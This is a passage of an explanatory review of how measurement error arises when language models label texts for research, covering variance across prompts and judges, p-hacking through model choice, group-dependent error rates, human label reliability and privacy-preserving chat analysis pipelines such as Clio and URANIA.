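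Messing found the same pattern in simulations. In an earlier version of the paper, intervals from a single configuration contained the target 45 per cent of the time with 20 items and 5 per cent with 2,000. That simulation gave prompts, judges and temperatures equally large effects to make the drop in coverage easy to see, so it doesn't show how large the drop usually is. The same version tested 45 real configurations on each of several tasks. The usual 95 per cent intervals contained the average of all configurations 80 per cent of the time for safety labels and 49 per cent of the time for ratings of how conservative a text was. In the November 2026 version, the usual standard errors for these two kinds of task are 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones.

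### Two experiments with different sources of variance

The safety experiment used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. Four chatbots each answered 36 prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judge models labelled each response safe or unsafe eight times for every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls. They labelled 94 per cent of the responses safe, and most of the variance came from the few borderline cases.

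The other experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so it needed no judge. The "model" factor was therefore the model answering the questions. The November 2026 version divides the variance of the average score as follows.

| Source | Safety labels | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall differences between models | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Differences between items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
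| Item × model | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt × model | 12.4% | Included in the 2.7% below |
| All prompt terms together | Not given as one figure | 2.7% |

For safety labels, the overall differences between judges and the prompt-by-judge interaction make up 56 per cent of the variance. Adding items doesn't shrink either component, so it can reduce the standard error by at most a quarter. For MMLU, most of the variance comes from differences in question difficulty, so adding questions reduces the standard error a great deal.

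Messing used the MMLU results to test whether variance estimates lead to better designs. Asking each question three times spent two-thirds of the budget on repeats and produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design chosen with the estimates. Asking as many different questions as possible, once each, worked until the questions ran out, after which a larger budget didn't reduce the error further. The design chosen with the estimates used the remaining calls for other prompt wordings and ended with about half the error. Because MMLU has an answer key, this was an improvement in accuracy and not only in consistency.

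For the safety labels, an earlier version of the paper recommended adding items first, whereas the November 2026 version recommends adding judges. The earlier version named the item-by-judge interaction as the largest source, at about 44 per cent, but that was its share of the variance among individual scores. Averaging over 141 items shrinks this interaction but not the overall differences between judges, and the formula in the earlier version's worked example had no term for those differences. The formula needs that term if the analyst would have accepted other judges, but not if the analyst wants only the combined verdict of these three.

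Using better judges may not reduce disagreement between them. In the earlier version, Messing had several panels label 24 of the safety items. The item-by-judge interaction made up 60.6 per cent of the variance for three frontier models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 23.8 per cent for the original panel, which mixed stronger and weaker models. He concludes that the disagreement is genuine and does not come from weak judges. But the evidence is thin. The original panel's share was 44 per cent on the full set and 24 per cent on this subset, so the figure depends heavily on which items are included. The share can also rise because other sources of variance shrink, even if the judges disagree no more than before.

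### Choosing a design from a pilot

A fully crossed experiment on every document would cost far more than the original pipeline. Analysts can instead run a pilot on a few documents and put the estimated variances into the formula. For the safety labels, Messing compared 360 possible designs. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the predicted standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduced the error by only a further 5 per cent.

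A small pilot can identify the largest source of variance even if it doesn't measure it precisely. The earlier version compared a pilot of 4,050 calls, costing $16, with a full run of 54,000 calls on the political texts. The pilot predicted the full run's variance to within 5.8 per cent when judges chose the more conservative of two texts, but its prediction was 25.5 per cent too low when they rated texts on a five-point scale. It correctly identified the largest source in both cases. The pilot was a subset of the full run's data, which made the two more likely to agree.

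The cheapest pilot that Messing suggests uses 30 items, two prompts and three repeats. It takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar, but it has only one judge, so it would have missed the largest source of variance in the safety experiment. Even three judges give an imprecise estimate of how much judges vary. If their overall differences follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. An analyst who treats the estimate as exact in the formula will still get intervals that are too narrow. In the earlier version's simulations, intervals based on three levels of a factor contained the target 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although simulating new data from the fitted model largely corrected this.

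### How much does the prompt matter?

Messing found that accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompt wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitated document retrieval, and also found that prompts contributed little variance compared with other sources. Yet *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that prompt design moved benchmark accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some kinds of task and lowering it on others. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found shifts of 12 to 85 percentage points from changes in the prompt, the context, the category definition or the model.

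Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies varied the prompt in different ways. Messing had a model paraphrase one instruction, and he acknowledges that paraphrases may be more alike than prompts written by different researchers. Camuffo and colleagues also changed how the prompt defined what was being labelled. Such a change can alter the question, and then part of the shift in results is specification error. In generalizability theory, the analyst decides which prompts are acceptable substitutes for one another, and a narrow choice will make any pipeline look stable.

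*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) changes one component at a time, which makes their effects easier to compare. Its SILICON framework divides annotation error into four sources: the guidelines that define the categories, the human reference labels, the rest of the prompt, and the model. The April 2026 version reports the results of testing the framework on labelling tasks from management research.

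| Source | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | One-shot guidelines and guidelines refined over rounds of discussion | Refinement raised the model's kappa by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Reference labels | Annotators who had helped refine the guidelines and annotators who had not | The first group's agreement with one another was 0.1 to 0.4 higher |
| Rest of the prompt | The same guidelines in the system message and in the user's message | No statistically detectable difference |
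| Model | Seven models with the same prompt | Kappa from 0.82 to 0.94 for sentiment, and from 0.22 to 0.74 for spotting failed conversations |

The definition of the category mattered much more than its place in the prompt. But the comparison favours the refined guidelines, because the people who produced the reference labels had followed them. It shows that clearer rules bring the model's labels closer to theirs, but those people could still have settled on the wrong rule for the analyst's purpose.

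### Bias that every configuration shares

A crossed experiment measures only differences between configurations. If all the judges make the same mistake, it shifts the overall mean but does not appear in the variance estimates.

In the example of 100,000 documents, the model flagged 7.1 per cent of those it labelled. Suppose two more judges flag 6.5 and 7.7 per cent. The average is 7.1 per cent, and the spread between the judges gives it a standard error of 0.35 points, for a 95 per cent interval from 6.4 to 7.8 per cent. But the true share among these documents is 4.7 per cent, so all three judges overcount. Judge *m*'s error can be written as *B* + *d*ₘ, where *B* is the error all judges share and *d*ₘ is specific to judge *m*. Averaging over more judges shrinks the contribution of the *d*ₘ terms but does not change *B*.

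In Messing's pilot, LLM judges compared pairs of political texts and chose the second text about 81 per cent of the time. He then balanced the order of the texts, so that judges with no preference for a position would choose each position about equally often. On average, they still chose the second text 66 per cent of the time and the first 34 per cent. These averages describe none of the judges well. Depending on the configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first text in 5 to 15 per cent of pairs, GPT-4o in 22 to 34 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 to 71 per cent.

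Averaging does remove some errors. In another test in the earlier version, nine people classified 50 chatbot responses about state institutions. Single configurations matched the people's majority label 76.3 per cent of the time, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2 per cent. Accuracy was 100 per cent on the third of responses where configurations varied least and 54.6 per cent on the third where they varied most. Disagreement between configurations is therefore useful for choosing which documents people should read. But each third had fewer than 20 responses, so the perfect score is weak evidence that people can safely skip documents with stable labels. Kohli's nine models also sometimes all gave the same wrong label.

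Human reference labels can reveal a shared bias, but only if the people do not share it too. Cheng and colleagues derive what happens when they do. Let *T* be the share of items that the model labels correctly and *e* the share that the people label incorrectly. For yes-or-no labels, if the people are equally likely to err on cases and non-cases, the model agrees with the people on a share

(1 − 2*e*)*T* + *e* + *J*

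of items. The first two terms give the agreement that would result if, for items with the same true label, the model's mistakes were unrelated to the people's. *J* is the extra agreement that arises when both tend to give the same answer to the same items, right or wrong. Suppose the people are wrong on 10 per cent of items. A perfect model has *J* = 0 and agrees with them 90 per cent of the time. A model that copies all their mistakes is only 90 per cent accurate, yet it agrees with them every time, with *J* = 0.18. An analyst who picked the model with the highest agreement would pick the worse one.

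Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this when models labelled the intent of remarks in customer-service conversations. Most models agreed more with annotators who had only read the guidelines than with those who had helped refine them, even though the guideline-only annotators had a kappa of just 0.23 with one another. The researchers also estimated *J* for the best model on each task, using items on which all three of the better-prepared annotators agreed. Its absolute value was 0.01 or less on four of six tasks. Because they counted unanimous labels as correct, this estimate cannot detect a mistake that the model and all three annotators share.

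### Missing documents and earlier stages

A crossed experiment uses only items that entered the collection. Coverage error, such as the 0.3 points in the 100,000-document example, is the same for every judge, prompt and temperature, so it adds nothing to the measured variance. Messing makes the same point about a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech.

The framework also models one stage at a time. In the safety experiment, the judges labelled a fixed set of responses, so the experiment did not measure how the share of safe responses might have changed if the chatbots had answered again. A document pipeline has the same problem when an analyst varies the labelling prompt but keeps the converted text and extracted passages fixed. Camuffo and colleagues describe pipelines that extract passages, check their relevance and then score them, and they treat each step as contributing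 variance to the result.

The earlier version of Messing's paper gives a formula for two stages in sequence. If *X* is the first stage's output and *Y* the second's, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *X*]).

The first term is the average variance that the second stage adds when its input stays the same. The second term is the variance caused by changes in that input. An experiment on the second stage alone measures only the first term.

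To include the second term, the analyst has to vary the early stages too and rerun every later stage. Two text converters, two extraction prompts and two labelling models make eight versions of the pipeline. Running all eight on the same sample of documents would show how much the final share depends on each choice, and whether changing the converter matters more with one labelling model than with the other. Each additional choice between two options doubles the number of versions, so a pilot is even more useful here than for a single stage. A passage that both converters lose would still be missing from all eight results.

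## Experiments that compare conclusions drawn from model labels and from human labels

A comparison with human labels can reveal a mistake that every model and prompt makes, which a crossed experiment cannot do. Most such comparisons check how often the two sets of labels agree. In a few recent experiments, researchers instead repeated a whole analysis with model labels in place of human ones and checked whether they reached the same conclusion.

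Most of these analyses compare groups. Error rates often differ between the groups, and the usual measures of accuracy do not reveal this. When the error rates are the same, false positives cancel out of the difference between groups, which should make comparisons safer than analyses of totals.

### How often the conclusion changes

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), used 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task and produced 13 million labels.

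The researchers then split the texts for each task into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses, each with the human labels and with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only one set of labels gave a statistically significant difference (p below 0.05), or if both did but in opposite directions.

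| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels show no difference, model labels show one | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Human labels show a difference, model labels show none | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Human labels show a difference, model labels show the opposite | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Wrong conclusions, if half the hypotheses are true | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

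GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions among the 18 models, while the smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40 per cent on average.

The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent, with some models, for classifying political ideology or factual claims. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed with one another. Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict the wrong conclusions from the task, the model, its F1, the style of prompt and how close the result was to the significance threshold. Together these factors explained only 15 per cent of the variation, so an analyst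 could not have used them to identify which conclusions to distrust.

The 31 per cent figure counts a conclusion as wrong if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels give 0.06, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates approached 70 per cent near the significance threshold, but they remained substantial far from it. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Larger models did better, so current ones probably would too, but the gains from size were slowing. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' error rate by 13.6 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

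### Choosing the result

The "hacking" in Baumann and colleagues' title refers to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. With an LLM, a researcher can do this by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1 per cent of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3 per cent. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference for 69.7 per cent of hypotheses and hide a true one for 68.1 per cent.

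These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and 90 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive 99 per cent of the time, even with unbiased labels. The real tests used the same documents, so they were far from independent, but the percentages still measure a researcher's freedom to choose rather than how often an honest researcher goes wrong. Card notes in *Language Model Hacking* that a second paper, from Purdue University, also found considerable latitude to produce a desired result.

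A reader who sees only the published combination of model and prompt cannot tell whether the researchers tried others. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried. This would make deliberate selection harder, but the one-in-three error rate applies to researchers who choose in good faith.

### Two published studies, repeated with model labels

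Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, looked at the size of the error in two real findings. One came from a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US elementary schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44 for essays on social studies. Yang and Wang had eight LLMs score the same essays with the same rubric. All eight gave a positive and significant effect, but the estimates ran from 0.19 to 0.35, so every model understated the benefit.

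Gemma 3 27B's scores gave the estimate closest to the original effect, although their correlation with the raters' scores was 0.65 and the highest among the models was 0.73. A model can rank essays well and still score those from the programme too low.

The other finding was that Russian state television credits Russian officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With labels from crowdworkers, the gap was about 0.24. Labels from some of the eight LLMs reproduced the finding, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B led to the opposite conclusion. Deciding whether a report attributes the news to officials takes judgement, and on half of the news items Gemma's labels differed from those of one of the models that reproduced the finding.

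### Errors that shrink a difference and errors that create one

Yang and Wang used a simulation to show why an accurate model can distort conclusions more than an inaccurate one. The simulation had 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug, and three labellers who read the patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
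|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of patients wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random mistakes weakened the estimated effect. There were fewer than half as many mistakes that depended on whether the patient took the drug, but these could shift the estimate more, and in either direction.

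Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a general version of this. It is easiest to follow for two groups, with true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂. Let *s* be the model's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate (1 − specificity) over the whole collection, and let *s*₁, *f*₁, *s*₂ and *f*₂ be the same rates within each group. The difference between the flagged shares is then

(*s* − *f*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)
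+ (1 − *p*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*) − (1 − *p*₁)(*f*₁ − *f*)
+ *p*₂(*s*₂ − *s*) − *p*₁(*s*₁ − *s*).

The top line is the formula given earlier for two groups with the same error rates. When the rates are the same, the other two lines are zero, so errors can shrink a difference between the groups but cannot create or reverse one, provided the model flags cases more often than non-cases.

The middle line appears when the model raises more false alarms in one group, and the bottom line appears when it misses more cases in one group. Both can be large even if the groups are actually identical. Yue and Vance prove that the same split holds for any result that is a weighted sum of the labels, such as the slope of a trend line.

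They give a small example. Suppose 10 per cent of comments are toxic at every depth of an online discussion. A model finds 80 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. At depth *d*, it flags

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × (0.05 + 0.01*d*) = 0.125 + 0.009*d*

of the comments. Toxicity appears to rise by 0.9 points per level, although it does not rise at all.

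Errors of this kind probably explain part of what Baumann and colleagues found. Random labels produced false differences for only 8 per cent of hypotheses, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-4o's labels, which suggests that GPT-4o's errors often differed between the groups. Just over half of the splits used keywords, such as whether a tweet contained "Trump". GPT-4o could see those words, so they may have influenced its labels.

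### A false rise in toxicity

Yue and Vance studied a dataset of 1.25 million comments on news articles. Crowdworkers had rated every comment, usually four to a comment, and Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was. By this rule, 7.6 per cent of the comments were toxic. Yue and Vance then asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question the raters had answered.

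One experiment tested whether discussions become more toxic as reply chains get longer. In the human labels, toxicity falls slightly, by 0.12 percentage points for each level of reply, but in Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93 points per level, or 4.7 points over five levels.

The word "you" caused Haiku's false rise. Haiku flagged 12 per cent of non-toxic comments that contained no form of the word and 51 per cent of those that contained four or more. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6 and 10 per cent. People say "you" more often when they reply to one another. The word appeared in 23 per cent of non-toxic comments that opened a thread and in 61 per cent of those six or more levels down. When Yue and Vance compared only comments that used forms of "you" the same number of times, the false rise disappeared.

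Comments that contain "you" might differ in other ways, for example by being more argumentative, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Yue and Vance rewrote all 24,116 comments containing "you" in a 5 per cent sample of the articles, and ran smaller tests on comments that few or no raters had called toxic.

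| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the slope, original comments (points per level) | +1.23 | +1.43 |
| Error in the slope, "you" changed to "they" | +0.40 | +0.38 |
| Non-toxic deep replies with "you" that the model flagged | 28.4% | 33.6% |
| The same replies with "they" | 19.5% | 21.9% |
| Non-toxic deep replies with "they" that the model flagged | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| The same replies with "you" | 14.6% | 20.1% |

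Removing "you" from comments eliminated about two-thirds of Haiku's error in the slope, and adding it made the model flag more comments. This is strong evidence that the word itself affects Haiku's labels. However, nobody rated the edited comments, and an insult may really be milder when it is aimed at "they" rather than "you".

To check whether the model could have noticed toxicity that the raters missed, Yue and Vance looked at the non-toxic comments that had received no votes for toxicity, insult or anything similar. Even among these, Haiku flagged 8.3 per cent of the comments without "you" and 42.9 per cent of those that used it four or more times. A separate group of raters, who could see the comment each reply answered, also found a slight fall with depth.

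Three obvious remedies increased Haiku's error in the slope among replies. Showing it the earlier comment raised the error from 1.29 to 1.59 points, telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic added 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length before answering added 0.83. Requiring it to flag only as many comments as the raters did reduced the error to 0.39 points. Under the same restriction, four of five open-weight models had errors of 0.18 to 0.26 points, and Yue and Vance detected no error for the fifth, Gemma.

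Detoxify, an older program built to detect toxicity, showed almost no rise. Yue and Vance use it as a stand-in for Google's Perspective, which produced most of the published measurements and shuts down at the end of 2026. Researchers who replace Perspective with an LLM could conclude that discussions have begun to escalate when only the measuring tool has changed.

Haiku also over-flagged "you" in discussions from Reddit and Gab, but less strongly and with a different effect. The human labels showed hate speech falling steeply with depth. In Haiku's labels the fall was about half as steep, at 1.19 points per level instead of 2.52 on Reddit and 1.01 instead of 1.95 on Gab.

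### Why high agreement is not enough

An analyst would usually check Haiku by measuring its agreement with human labels on a few hundred comments. Yue and Vance show that this reveals little about a trend, because Cohen's kappa depends only on the number of missed cases and false alarms, not on where in the discussion they occur.

Suppose a model flags the same number of news comments as toxic as the raters did, with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent. It labels 98.6 per cent of all comments correctly, but misses about 8,800 toxic comments and wrongly flags about 8,800 others. If the missed comments are all near the top of the threads and the wrongly flagged ones are all near the bottom, toxicity appears to rise by 1.65 points per level. If the positions are swapped, it appears to fall by 1.30 points per level. Any slope in between is also possible, to within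 a very small difference. At a kappa of 0.5, the possible slopes range from −3.02 to +7.12.

These are worst cases, and real models' errors do not fall in such damaging patterns. Across all of Yue and Vance's tests, higher kappa usually went with smaller errors in the slope, and no labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or produced a false significant one. The LLMs' kappas on the news comments were much lower, between 0.10 and 0.33, while a single human rater reached 0.43.

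But kappa was a poor guide for choosing between similar candidates. When all seven LLMs flagged the same share of comments, the two Claude models agreed best with the human labels but distorted the slope most. Giving Haiku eight labelled examples raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased its error by 0.29 points.

A more useful check is to measure agreement separately at each depth, or in each group the analyst intends to compare. An analyst can also calculate the trend using only items that people labelled as non-cases, where every flag is a false alarm. This trend was +1.02 points per level for Haiku and +0.01 for a single human rater.

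### Why the standard correction made things worse

The usual correction for a difference follows the same logic as the Rogan-Gladen formula and divides the apparent difference by *s* − *f* (about 0.46 for Haiku). If the errors were uniform, this would undo the shrinkage exactly.

Haiku's slope of +0.93 is the sum of the true slope after shrinkage, 0.46 × (−0.12) or about −0.06, and about +0.99 from errors that vary with depth. Dividing by 0.46 to correct for shrinkage restores the first part to −0.12 but also enlarges the second to +2.14, so the corrected slope is +2.02. Yue and Vance tried this correction on 441 combinations of labeller, dataset and result, and it moved the estimate further from the human one in 56 per cent of them.

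The mistake is to use one pair of error rates for all comments. An analyst can instead estimate the rates separately at each depth, or use the sample-based corrections that Baumann et al. and Yue and Vance both tested.

### Models that err in opposite directions

Different models can also distort the same total in opposite directions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used three open-weight, 7-billion-parameter models to label tweets for six tasks under four prompts. People had labelled 43 per cent of 500 tweets as hate speech. With a neutral prompt, the models' results on those tweets were as follows:

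| | Hate speech missed | Other tweets flagged | Reported share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Mistral and Qwen applied the label far too often. Zephyr used the offensive-language label too rarely, missing 73 per cent of the offensive tweets and flagging only 3 per cent of the rest. Someone who switched models halfway through a project could therefore find a large change in online abuse even if the actual level had stayed the same.

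Zephyr's count of hateful tweets is exactly right, but only because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. With the same error rates, it would label 28 per cent of a collection as hateful when the true share was 10 per cent.

All three models underestimated opposition to abortion in a set of 280 tweets. People labelled 67.5 per cent of the tweets as opposed, while Zephyr labelled 27.9 per cent that way and the other two models 43.9 per cent each, because the models chose the label for no clear position too often. Since all three erred in the same direction, averaging their estimates would not have corrected the error. Rewording the prompt did not correct it either. Mistral's figure ranged from 37.1 to 53.9 per cent across four prompts, and the highest was still 13.6 points below the human figure.

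Kotte suspects that training the models to be harmless and balanced caused these errors, but the three models differ in too many ways to confirm this. They are also much weaker than current models, and the abortion tweets cover a single topic, so the exact figures have little relevance to a pipeline built today.

### When the human labels are unreliable

All of these experiments treat human labels as the truth, although people also make mistakes and disagree. Yue and Vance show how much labels can depend on who assigns them and how. The original raters called 7.2 per cent of one set of replies toxic, but raters who could also see the comment each reply answered called only 1.2 per cent of them toxic. Neither group was necessarily careless, since they had different information.

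The number of raters also affects the estimate. With all the raters' votes, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to any other comment. With one randomly chosen rater per comment, the ratio was 1.63. Individual raters make fairly uniform errors, which weaken the association just as uniform model errors would. Published associations based on one human label per text may therefore be too small.

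Human disagreement also provides a benchmark for the models, whose error rates should be compared with a person's rather than with zero. Yue and Vance drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and tested each sample for a trend with depth. A single rater's labels led to a different conclusion from the other raters' majority in 15 to 37 per cent of samples, but never to the opposite conclusion. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the human majority in 70 to 100 per cent of samples, and to the opposite conclusion in up to 48 per cent.

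Baumann and colleagues made their reference labels more reliable by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. But real collections contain ambiguous texts, and models may do worse on them. More than a third of their tasks had only one human label per text, so they could not use disagreement to find mistakes in those tasks. They acknowledge that errors in the human labels could make their rates too high or too low.

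Other researchers have checked both sets of labels against the texts. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) evaluated a sample of passages that models had highlighted, for example as propaganda, and then a smaller sample that people had highlighted, using the same method. It rated 49.5 per cent of the models' annotations as correct and 45.3 per cent of the people's. The models' correct annotations had only a 24 per cent overlap with the human ones, by a strict count of characters, so a comparison with the human labels would have counted much of this correct work as error.

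*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined texts about the minimum wage on which models and annotators had disagreed. Both labels were wrong in four of 35 disagreements with OpenAI's o3-mini. Checking only disagreements favors the model, because it can reveal that apparent model errors were human errors but cannot reveal errors that the model and the annotators share.

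### Separating ambiguity from model error

To separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from those caused by the model, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* uses a small test with people. Two education graduate students labelled 40 items for each of four tasks, using the same instructions as the model. If *h* is their error rate against the reference labels and *m* is the model's, the method attributes

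*hm* / (*h* + *m*)

to the task and the rest of *m* to the model. It does this separately for near misses, where the label is one category away on a scale, and for larger mistakes.

The part attributed to the task changed by less than 1 per cent between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, but the formula almost guarantees a small change, so this is weak evidence that upgrading a model does little about ambiguity. Suppose people are wrong on 10 per cent of items and a new model lowers the model error rate from 40 to 30 per cent. The task's part falls only from 8 to 7.5 per cent, whatever caused the improvement. If people and the model have the same error rate, the formula attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task, even if both made the same mistakes on the same items. A better test would check whether people and the model make errors on the same items.

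A simpler approach is to test the model only on items that human annotators agree on. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) did this with comments about computer security. Even on these easier items, the models generally could not match the human annotators, except for certain categories and certain models, so ambiguity did not explain all of their errors.

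Some of the remaining errors may occur because the model understands the category differently from how the dataset defines it. Researchers at Caltech asked models to explain concepts such as toxicity in their own words and compared the answers with each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. An analyst can run this check before labelling, though it might not have caught Haiku's response to "you", because a model can define toxicity correctly and still apply the definition badly.

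## Tests on data with known answers or planted errors

Comparing a model's labels with people's requires texts that people are allowed to read and have time to label. If the texts are private or too numerous, researchers can test the pipeline on artificial or public documents, or plant facts and errors and check how the pipeline handles them. They then know the right answers and can score the pipeline from start to finish. The results are useful only if the pipeline handles the test material much as it handles the real texts.

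### Clio and its artificial chats

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline Anthropic built to learn what people use its Claude chatbot for without having staff read their conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarises each chat in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and the standard k-means algorithm groups neighbouring summaries into clusters. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster after reading a sample of summaries from inside it and from just outside it, and also sorts the clusters into broader categories. Analysts see the named groups and their sizes, but no chats. A run on 100,000 chats cost about $49.

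To test Clio, researchers wrote a list of 20 topics, such as financial planning. They had Claude invent narrower subjects within each topic and write 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these chats without access to the list. The researchers then gave it the list, and it assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Clio put 94 per cent of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 per cent for Georgian to 95.4 per cent for English.

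Accuracy was 84 per cent on a second set of chats, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that some of these topics overlapped and that Claude was evasive about them when writing and analysing the chats.

Like other accuracy rates, the 94 per cent does not give the error in each topic's total. If Clio misclassified 6 per cent of the chats on every topic, spread evenly over the other 19, a topic with a true share of 1 per cent would keep 0.94 percentage points and gain 0.31 from the others, so Clio would report 1.25 per cent. A topic with a true share of 0.1 per cent would appear as 0.41 per cent, about four times its true share.

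In normal use, Clio also has no list of topics and creates its own. When it did this for the artificial chats, most of its categories made sense. But it put many of the questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology, and it divided most of the book discussions between a category for literature and one for politics, culture and society. Several clusters can also describe the same behaviour. Clio's estimate that web and mobile app development makes up over 10 per cent of Claude chats depends partly on where it drew the boundaries between categories, which the 94 per cent test did not measure.

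A few authorised staff could read real chats, so the researchers also checked each stage by hand. Summaries were accurate for 93 per cent of 100 randomly chosen chats. About 3 per cent of the chats in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there, and 95 per cent of the broader categories had accurate titles. Multiplying the three success rates (93, 97 and 95 per cent) gives 86 per cent, well below the 94 per cent on artificial chats.

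The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a chat with a flawed summary can still be assigned to the right broad topic. The artificial chats were also probably easier. The summaries of real chats failed mainly by leaving out some of the requests in long chats on several topics, whereas each artificial chat started from a single narrow subject. Claude had also written the artificial chats, perhaps in language that is easiest for it to summarise.

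### What minimum group sizes remove

To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few chats. How much this distorts a total depends on how the clustering divides the topic. Suppose a million chats include 20,000 about rare diseases, with 50 chats on each of 400 diseases, and the minimum size is 100 chats. If each disease forms its own cluster, Clio discards all 20,000, and a use that accounts for 2 per cent of chats disappears from the results. If the algorithm groups the diseases together, Clio keeps all 20,000. A rare topic can also end up in a larger cluster whose name doesn't indicate that the topic is there.

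Unusual topics and small communities are the most likely to fall below the minimum, so the losses are not random. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum sizes and lets only a few staff see the results.

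An analyst who has to discard small clusters can at least publish the share of chats in them. Readers could then apply the worst-case bounds for missing documents. If the discarded clusters held 4 per cent of all chats, the true share of a topic reported at 2 per cent could be as high as 6 per cent.

### The cost of a formal privacy guarantee

Clio's safeguards reduce the risk of exposing someone's information but do not come with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by limiting how much any single chat can affect the published result. Let *M*(*x*) be the output for a collection of chats *x*, and let *x*′ be the same collection with one chat added or removed. For every set of possible outputs *E*, the method must satisfy

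P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline at Google that meets this definition. It adds random noise when it chooses the cluster centres, counts the chats in each cluster and counts keywords. A model then writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords alone. They ran the pipeline on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified version of Clio that did not meet the definition, treating that version's topics as the correct ones.

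| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics recovered | Judge model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
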